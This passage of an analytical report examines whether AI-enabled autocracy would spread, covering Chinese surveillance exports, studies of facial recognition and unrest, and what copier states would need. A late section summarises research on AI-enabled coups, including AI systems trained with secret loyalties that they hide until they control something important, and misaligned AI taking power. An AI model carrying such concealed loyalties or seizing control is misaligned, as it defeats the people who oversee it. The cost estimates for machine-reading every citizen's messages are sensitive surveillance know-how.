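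In later testimony to a US congressional commission, Greitens (2025) reported a stronger result from work with Edward Goldring. The best predictor of which countries had received Chinese surveillance technology was whether they had a strategic partnership with China, and at what level. A partnership involves much more than aid, so this result need not contradict the finding that aid makes no difference. Partnerships also change slowly, so they can help explain which countries buy the technology, while unrest helps explain when they buy it. They can reflect the buyer's demand as well as China's promotion, because a president who wants Chinese police equipment has a good reason to sign one.

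China's government has built a large system of support for its exporters. *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (Thibaut, 2026) describes the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign infrastructure and investment. State policy banks help finance deals. Companies sell phone networks, data centres, software and rules for governing them as a bundle, sometimes with AI systems designed for places with little computing power. Since 2023 the programme has focused more on training, technical standards and diplomacy about how to govern AI. On policing, China has signed at least 205 security agreements with more than 74 countries since 2006, according to a June 2026 notice published alongside the Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025).

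The Digital Silk Road is less centralized than its name suggests. Beijing sets broad priorities, but companies choose most of the projects, and some companies attach the official label to deals they had already planned. Counting every project under the label as a state export would exaggerate the government's role.

Thibaut's account of bundling shows a kind of influence that the studies of single purchases would miss. By 2021 Huawei had built about half of Africa's 3G networks and around 70% of its 4G networks. Governments wanted these networks for ordinary reasons, mainly because their citizens wanted phones. But a ministry that already runs Chinese equipment will find Chinese cameras and data centres easier to connect, and a change of supplier expensive. When it buys surveillance software ten years later, it may choose freely but from options that the first contract narrowed. Thibaut also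 describes growing worries in buyer countries about debt, privacy and long-term dependence, so some governments may leave Chinese suppliers despite the cost.

A government that would not have bought a surveillance system without a Chinese seller might still have cracked down by other means. Suppose that 20 governments facing protests buy Chinese systems and use them to crack down (all figures are invented). Without Chinese sellers, 12 would have bought something similar elsewhere, 5 would have hired more police and informers, and 3 would have put up with the protests. Chinese supply accounts for 8 of the 20 purchases but only 3 of the 20 crackdowns.

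Nobody has measured these proportions. The seller probably matters most for a poor government that could not have afforded a command centre without a foreign loan, and least for a middle-income autocracy that can pay for its own cameras and choose among companies from several countries. Evidence about the Digital Silk Road cannot settle this, because it mostly describes the loans and training courses China offers, not what officials would have done without them.

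### Survival, ideology and accumulation

Most scholars think governments today borrow from each other more to stay in power than out of ideology. If so, laws and tools should spread between governments with little else in common, and they often do. Provisions like Egypt's rules for foreign NGOs appeared in Turkey, Eritrea, Ethiopia and Sudan, whose governments shared no doctrine. Russia adapted an American law, and many buyers of Chinese surveillance cameras have shown no interest in communism.

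The evidence that governments adopt these laws and tools to stay in power is more mixed. Governments bought surveillance AI in years of unrest, which fits a fear of losing power. But Glasius and colleagues found that neither mass protests at home nor protests in nearby countries led governments to restrict NGOs more. Laws take time to pass and do little against protests already under way, so governments may pass them in quiet years as a precaution. Or governments may always have wanted weaker NGOs and acted once restricting them became respectable. Much of the Kyrgyz copying could be explained simply by a wish to save work.

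If rulers borrow mainly to stay in power, an AI-enabled autocracy would spread mostly to governments that already wanted more control, and they would copy only the parts that solved an immediate problem. This is probably the best description of the borrowing so far.

A government could change its regime without meaning to by accumulating tools. Suppose a weak democracy passes a law that lets officials close NGOs for vague reasons, then one that lets police read private messages, and later installs cameras that can identify everyone at a rally. Voters can still remove a government that has only one of these tools. If it had all three, the opposition would have to raise money, plan and meet while officials watched and could shut down its organizations. The president would also have more reason to fear defeat, because the next government would inherit the same tools.

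Beraja and colleagues provide some evidence that fits this account. Among 46 weak democracies and autocracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw a larger fall in the quality of their elections between the mid-2000s and about 2020. Only one of 21 heavy buyers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 light buyers. With so few cases, this gap could easily be due to chance. If the six new consolidated democracies were spread at random over the 44 countries, the heavy buyers would include at most one of them about 11% of the time.

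Accumulation is plausible but unproven, because even a reliable correlation would not show that the cameras caused the decline in elections. A president who plans to rig the next election might buy cameras and weapons, and harass the opposition, all in the same year. Beraja and colleagues accept that the purchases and the decline may both result from a move towards more control. Purchases of American surveillance AI were associated with a similar, though less certain, decline in elections, which also suggests that the buyer's intentions mattered more than anything specific to Chinese technology.

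Better evidence would come from comparing governments that all wanted the same tool but did not all get it. For example, two similar governments might sign contracts for the same system, and one might then lose its financing because of problems in the lender's own country. The tool was probably responsible if elections deteriorated only in the country that got it, while deterioration in both would suggest that the presidents had found another way to undermine elections. Researchers could make the same comparison within a country if cities received cameras in an order unrelated to politics. They would need to look at opposition candidates, rallies and arrests, because burglary rates don't measure democracy. Police records showing how officers identified the organizers they arrested would also help.

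Court decisions can create similar comparisons for copied laws. An Egyptian court struck down the 1999 NGO law because of how parliament had passed it, and parliament enacted nearly the same text in 2002. If election-monitoring groups grew between the ruling and the new law, then shrank soon after 2002, the law probably weakened them. If they shrank throughout, the government's other methods would be a better explanation.

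## Whether AI-enabled rule would visibly work and could be reproduced

Other countries would copy the first AI-enabled autocracy only if they could see it succeed and their elites were able to build one too. Some governments buy surveillance AI, but it may not keep them in power, and few of them may be able to build a whole regime around it.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI helps an autocracy keep order comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studies whether facial recognition reduces unrest in the prefectures (areas one level below a province) whose police buy it. It uses news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and almost three million government contracts. In about 28,000 of these contracts, police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. One city police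 department's 2018 contract required a system that covered at least 30 million people, the population of the whole hypothetical state.

Police buy more AI where there is more unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less AI could make AI look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. On days when people are protesting somewhere in China, conditions such as rain, thunder and poor visibility affect whether others join in. They used these conditions to predict how much unrest each prefecture would have in each quarter, then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

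One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of weather that favors unrest by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have led to eight extra incidents led to six. Where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras without AI made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools. The lack of a clear effect from AI bought by these other institutions makes it less likely that police AI was only a sign of a competent local government.

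The main estimate is only about twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so a prefecture that bought police AI may also have changed its policing in other ways. The police might also have become better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues think this is unlikely because they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors care about to different degrees. They also say that China's stability does not yet rest mainly on AI.

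In the same study, AI companies that won their first police contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including software for commercial customers, and became three times as likely to start exporting. So repression and innovation can support each other within one industry, though a country needs much more than a successful facial-recognition industry to grow at 7% a year.

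### False alarms and missed threats

Facial recognition mostly helps police identify people they already want to find. Rulers would also like to know who is going to oppose them next. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that AI cannot predict this without serious drawbacks. A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for suspicion. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people, who may then become opponents. If it is high, they miss real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and they think better AI can change where the dilemma appears but cannot remove it.

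They give the example of a system that scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, with 99% accuracy. If it is right 99% of the time about both groups, it will probably catch all ten. It will also flag 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000 innocents. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a real threat. More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of people who are threats, $s$ the share of threats that the system catches, and $f$ the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. Then

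$$P(\text{threat} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. The formula would indeed stay the same, but better AI could lower $f$, which strongly affects the result. The table varies only $f$ in their example.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Innocents flagged per million | Share of flagged people who are real threats | Innocents flagged in a country of 30 million |
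|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | 300 |

At a rate of 0.01%, a security service could investigate everyone the system flagged, and 3,000 angry people in a country of thirty million would probably not endanger the ruler. The trade-off would still exist but would matter little.

A second check could produce such a rate. Suppose the police run everyone flagged, including the 10,000 innocents, through another system that uses different data and is also wrong 1% of the time. If the two systems make unrelated mistakes, only 100 innocents remain flagged, and the police still catch 9.8 of the ten threats on average. In practice more than 100 would remain, because the mistakes would often be related. For example, a student who reads banned books for a thesis would look suspicious in library records,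 search history and messages.

The government would also have trouble finding out its own error rate. Anyone can check whether a camera matched a face to the right name. But if the police arrest someone for supposedly planning a protest, nobody learns whether the protest would have happened. A system could therefore be wrong about most people for years while its operators believed they had prevented hundreds of uprisings. This supports Anastasopoulos and Lian's distinction between confirming who someone is, which AI does well, and judging millions of people the police know nothing specific about.

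The example also assumes that threats are rare, which is true only while the ruler is fairly secure. If 100,000 of the million people were ready to protest, the original 99% system would flag 99,000 of them and only 9,000 others. False alarms would no longer be the main problem. The police would have identified nearly all the likely protesters, but there would be too many to arrest.

### Adaptation and false data

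Anastasopoulos and Lian give two other reasons for thinking the dilemma will persist. People change their behaviour to avoid surveillance, and the data that reach the ruler are often false.

People have adapted well to older surveillance and censorship systems. Protesters in Hong Kong hid from cameras behind umbrellas and masks. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against pandemic lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words. A censorship system may also miss slang that appeared after it was trained.

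AI systems that read content at scale weaken this objection. A keyword filter misses a new nickname for the president until a censor adds it to the list, but a language model can often work out who is meant from the rest of the conversation. Reading everything may also be cheap. Suppose each of the thirty million citizens sends 100 messages a day, averaging 20 words each, and a model reads a million words for ten US cents (all invented figures). Reading every message would cost $6,000 a day, or about $2.2 million a year. Even ten times that would be a small part of the police budget of a country that size.

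People can still adapt by meeting in person and leaving their phones at home, which no language model can prevent. The objection that the opposition will adapt therefore still holds, but adapting has become harder. Ten friends can plan this way, but a movement that wants to fill a square next Saturday has to tell thousands of people when and where to come, which is hard to do without phones.

False data come partly from officials. A local official whose career depends on a quiet district may hide protests, or exaggerate threats when the central government demands vigilance. Companies may also overstate how accurate their systems are. The central government could also use content-reading systems to check officials' reports directly against citizens' complaints and posts.

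AI systems would help less with citizens pretending to be loyal, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. People who know that a machine reads their messages will write fewer critical ones, so a model trained on those messages will underestimate how many people are angry. A better model can't recover opinions that nobody expresses. This is probably the most durable of the objections, because better surveillance gives people more reason to hide what they think.

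### Protest under surveillance

China's experience in 2022 fits several of these objections. During the pandemic, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code that could determine whether they were allowed to travel or leave home. When a corruption scandal froze accounts at rural banks in Henan province, officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, arbitrary decisions like this added to the anger behind the November protests. On 7 December the government dropped many restrictions, though it also detained some protesters. Economic strain had also been growing, so the protests may not have been the main reason for the change.

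Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, argue that surveillance has not stopped people in China from protesting about unpaid wages, demolished homes and pollution, because it doesn't solve these problems. They cite the rising number of protests in the China Dissent Monitor, a database run by the American organization Freedom House. *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (Freedom House, 2025) recorded 1,392 incidents in the third quarter of 2025, 45% more than a year earlier.

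The numbers have since fallen. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) counted 846 incidents in the second quarter, down 45% from the year before. *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, gives a third-quarter count of 948, down 33%. But censorship of posts about protests could explain most of the fall in recorded protests, even if just as many people were protesting. In February 2026, China's internet regulator told social media platforms to remove content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that this halved the number of protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, between March and June.

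Neither the rise nor the fall in protests is strong evidence of whether the technology works. Without AI there might have been even more protests in 2025, and a regime can survive thousands of small protests a year. Workers led 44% of the protests in the third quarter of 2026 and homeowners 27%, and most such protesters want their wages or lower fees and are not trying to bring down the government. Civicus Monitor's *China* reports that the authorities quickly repress protests.

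Iran is a clearer example of failure. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect women who violated the rules on covering their hair, but many women kept defying them. In January 2026, millions joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign militias, and report that the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. The cameras did not prevent the uprising, but the government had bought them to enforce a dress code, so this is only a partial test of systems designed to find organizers.

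### When apparent success is enough

Elites can copy a regime that only seems to work. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people obey because they think the government might be watching them, even though it can't watch most of them. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison designed so that one guard could observe any inmate at any time.

The bluff can also impress foreigners. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) cites reports that staff looked through photographs to identify the jaywalkers whose faces appeared on Chinese billboards, although people assumed that facial recognition had done it. The police also wore smart glasses that could identify someone only if that person stood still for several seconds. A foreign interior minister who visited at the time might have ordered a system that did not yet exist, though the technology has improved a lot since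 then.

A copy could even benefit from the original's reputation. If people in a neighbouring country have heard that these cameras see everything, they may stay away from rallies as soon as the police install them. The effect would probably wear off faster in a badly run copy, where residents would often see the cameras break down. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after they see it make mistakes.

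Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge what works. Freedom House examined 2,970 Douyin posts about protests from the second half of 2025 and found that two-thirds had been deleted. A foreign official who judged China by the remaining posts would think it calmer than it is. But one who knew about the deletions might distrust even accurate good news from China, so secrecy can also keep a real success from persuading others.

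A country's size and wealth can also hide what AI contributed. China had a huge police force and many informers before it had facial recognition, and a rich state can prevent unrest by paying higher pensions. Beraja and colleagues could separate the effect of AI from such advantages only because they had hundreds of prefectures to compare. A foreign government looking at one successful country has no such comparison. If the hypothetical state of thirty million people had no oil and only an ordinary police force, it would be easier to credit its success to AI.

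### What a copier would need

To build an AI-enabled autocracy, a government would need AI models, computing power, data about its own citizens, obedient security forces and officials who can run the system.

Models are the easiest part to reproduce. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, and Anastasopoulos and Lian note that many of the widely available ones come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. A government that downloads a model can keep using it whatever the developer later decides. The most capable American models are mostly available only as online services, which the provider can withdraw. Even a Chinese operation evidently wanted an American model and could lose access to it. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, based in China and aligned with its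 government, that had been misusing Anthropic's Claude models since December 2025.

Governments can buy computing power, but a handful of companies, most prominently NVIDIA, dominate the production of advanced chips. How many chips a government needs depends on what it wants to do. Processing text takes little computing power compared with analysing video from a million cameras around the clock, so a poor autocracy could probably afford to read its citizens' messages long before it could afford to track their movements on camera.

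A company can supply cameras and software, but the faces, addresses and phone records must come from the country itself. Many states already have a population register, though it may be years out of date, and they may be unable to read messages on foreign encrypted apps. Sania and colleagues found that the AI systems they compared depended on centralized administrative data. The systems also depended on gaps in regulation and on staff who did not carry out the human checks meant to prevent abuse, neither of which an autocrat needs to import.

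An autocracy that uses AI for surveillance still needs security forces that will shoot when ordered to. Iran had cameras, but the regime would probably have fallen if its soldiers had refused to fire. A foreign state can lend troops for a while, as Iran's allies did, but a ruler who depends on them has to keep that state happy. Software may reduce the number of people needed. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits did desk jobs and fewer went on patrol. Departments that use AI need more people who can interpret its output.

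That expertise is part of administrative capacity, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. In *Not All Roads Lead to Moscow*, Daminov used 26 interviews to study how digital authoritarianism spread to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, then tested the argument on worldwide data from 2003 to 2021. What a regime gained from foreign examples depended on the capacity of its own state. Weaker states sometimes copied laws or systems but lacked the money or expertise to make them work. A parliament can copy a law quickly, as Kyrgyzstan's often did with Russian laws, but the state may still be unable to carry it out.

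Such differences persist even when the technology is cheap. For *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism* (2026), Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley interviewed 93 people about AI-made propaganda in Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey. They found that local political, economic and social conditions shaped its use more than the technology's capabilities did. Politicians mostly added AI to methods they already used, such as fake accounts and crudely edited videos. Propaganda is one of the easiest parts of AI-enabled rule to copy, because it needs no population register or police. If even propaganda varies this much between countries, whole regimes would probably vary more.

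Carrozza and colleagues are less reassuring about weak states. They think AI may help aspiring autocrats more than established ones, because governments can now buy important parts of a surveillance system ready-made. China built its system over decades, on top of neighbourhood committees and local party officials who already knew most residents. Their view is compatible with Daminov's finding if the ready-made systems need less skill to run than the older ones did, which is plausible but not certain.

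Daminov's data end in 2021, before language models were in wide use. Today's models can translate manuals, fix software and sort through reports, so a ministry with few experts could do more now than in 2021. They can't make a broken power grid reliable or stop a police chief from selling a police database to criminals. AI probably lowers the capacity a state needs to build an AI-enabled autocracy, but not to zero. The middle-income autocracies that are closest to having that capacity today would be the first to benefit.

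### Replacing the people a ruler needs

All this assumes that people continue to carry out the ruler's orders. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues, as Amodei does, that advanced AI could end the ruler's dependence on other people. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and tax officials, a small group or even one person could seize or keep power without anyone else's cooperation.

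Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly demand that military and government AI systems obey him or her instead of the law. Someone with access to a system's training could give the system a secret loyalty, which it would hide until it controlled something important. Or a few people, such as the leaders of an AI company, could have sole access to systems that plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else's.

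Loyal security forces and competent officials are the parts of an autocracy that a ruler cannot simply order from abroad. If the argument is right, a ruler could buy AI to replace both. Someone with an unreliable army and barely functioning ministries could then copy a regime that would be far out of reach today. The copy would probably last longer too, because there would be fewer generals to stage a coup.

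One objection is that the ruler would have to trust the AI instead. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who attempt such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems, which have aims of their own, to seize power. The plotters would rely on the AI to take control and could not easily use other humans to keep it in check. A cautious ruler might therefore keep the generals, though one with little to lose might accept the risk.

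Replacing people also takes time, so generals who feared for their positions, as interwar conservatives did, could stage a coup before the system was ready. A ruler might try to prevent a coup by automating desk work first and armed units last, and by calling each step an efficiency measure.

AI would make a ruler dependent on fewer people, and on different ones. Engineers would have to maintain the data centres, update the models and repair the drones, and a strike by 200 of them might do more harm than one by 20,000 policemen. So far there is little evidence that AI has replaced the people who matter most to a ruler. The fall in Chinese police hiring is a small step in that direction, but Carrozza and colleagues stress that the Communist Party's control still relies on a dense network of people.

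Importing the technology adds a risk that the original regime might not have faced, because whoever built the AI could have given it a secret loyalty. If a president bought an automated security force from another country, it might obey the seller in a crisis. Soldiers can betray a ruler too, but they rarely all take orders from the same foreign company. Downloading open-weight models reduces the risk that a supplier will cut off access, but the models could still have hidden loyalties, because it is hard to tell what a model was trained to do even with a copy of it.

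Governments already worry about dependence on foreign AI. Asmolov describes Russian narratives that present "Western AI" as a cultural threat and promote AI sovereignty, the idea that a state should control its own AI. A government that takes this idea seriously might build a weaker system of its own, which might fail.

### A modest advantage, a large one and dominance

How many governments would copy the first AI-enabled autocracy also depends on how much better it did than other countries.

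If AI gave the regime a modest advantage, its economy might grow half a percentage point a year faster than those of similar countries, and it might have somewhat less unrest. After ten years the country would be about 5% richer than otherwise, which few people abroad would notice or credit to its form of rule. Foreign interior ministries might still copy the most useful tools. Beraja and colleagues found an effect of this kind in China, large enough to interest police forces but too small to persuade a parliament to give up its power.

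To be worth copying, the autocracy must also outperform democracies that use AI. Suppose AI adds four percentage points to growth everywhere (an invented figure), raising the autocracy's growth from 3% to 7% and that of comparable democracies from 2.5% to 6.5%. Visitors to the autocracy would be impressed, but its lead would still be only half a point. An elite comparing the two would conclude that it needed to adopt AI but not to end elections. Democracies that prosper with AI would therefore weaken the argument that others would copy the autocracy, even if it did as well as its admirers hoped.

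A large advantage is possible if democracies are slow to adopt AI, or if strict control makes it much more productive. Suppose the autocracy's economy grows 7% a year while those of comparable democracies grow 2%. After ten years, its output would have risen about 60% relative to theirs. Few observers would attribute such a gap to luck, and leaders in many countries would want to know how the autocracy achieved it. Voluntary copying would probably be most common in this case, since the success would be obvious and other governments would still be free to choose.

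A large advantage would also frighten people. Democracies might restrict facial recognition at home or give courts more power over the security services, and generals elsewhere might remove a president who seemed too interested in the foreign model. Suppose the example raises the probability of an AI-enabled autocracy by ten percentage points in each of 40 countries, and lowers it by two points in each of 50 others that tighten their rules (invented figures again). The expected number of extra regimes is then three, instead of four without the tighter rules. The reaction could prevent more regimes if the countries that control advanced chips refused to sell them to any government building such a system, because many of the 40 could not then go ahead.

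The states that have the chips could also be autocracies. A successful regime that made its own AI might willingly sell it, sell a weaker version, or refuse to sell because it did not want equals. Its choice would affect how much imitators depended on it.

In the third case, the regime is so far ahead that no other country can resist it. It might be able to disable foreign armies or shut off most of the world's computing power. Other governments might then introduce similar systems because the regime told them to. More countries might end up under AI-enabled autocracy than in either of the other cases, but little of this would be contagion. The regime might even forbid independent copies, since they could become rivals. Governments that depended on its systems to survive would be more useful to it.

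A state of thirty million people is very unlikely to become this dominant. Anastasopoulos and Lian call China and the United States the two leading AI powers, and a few companies control the most advanced models. If a democracy became dominant instead, it could press other countries to keep their elections, although great powers have often supported friendly dictators when it suited them.

If the leading state used AI to speed up its own AI research, a large advantage could become dominance within a few years. Elites elsewhere would then have little time to watch the regime, decide that it worked and build their own. As a rough comparison from the interwar period, German troops were in Prague about six years after Hitler became chancellor.
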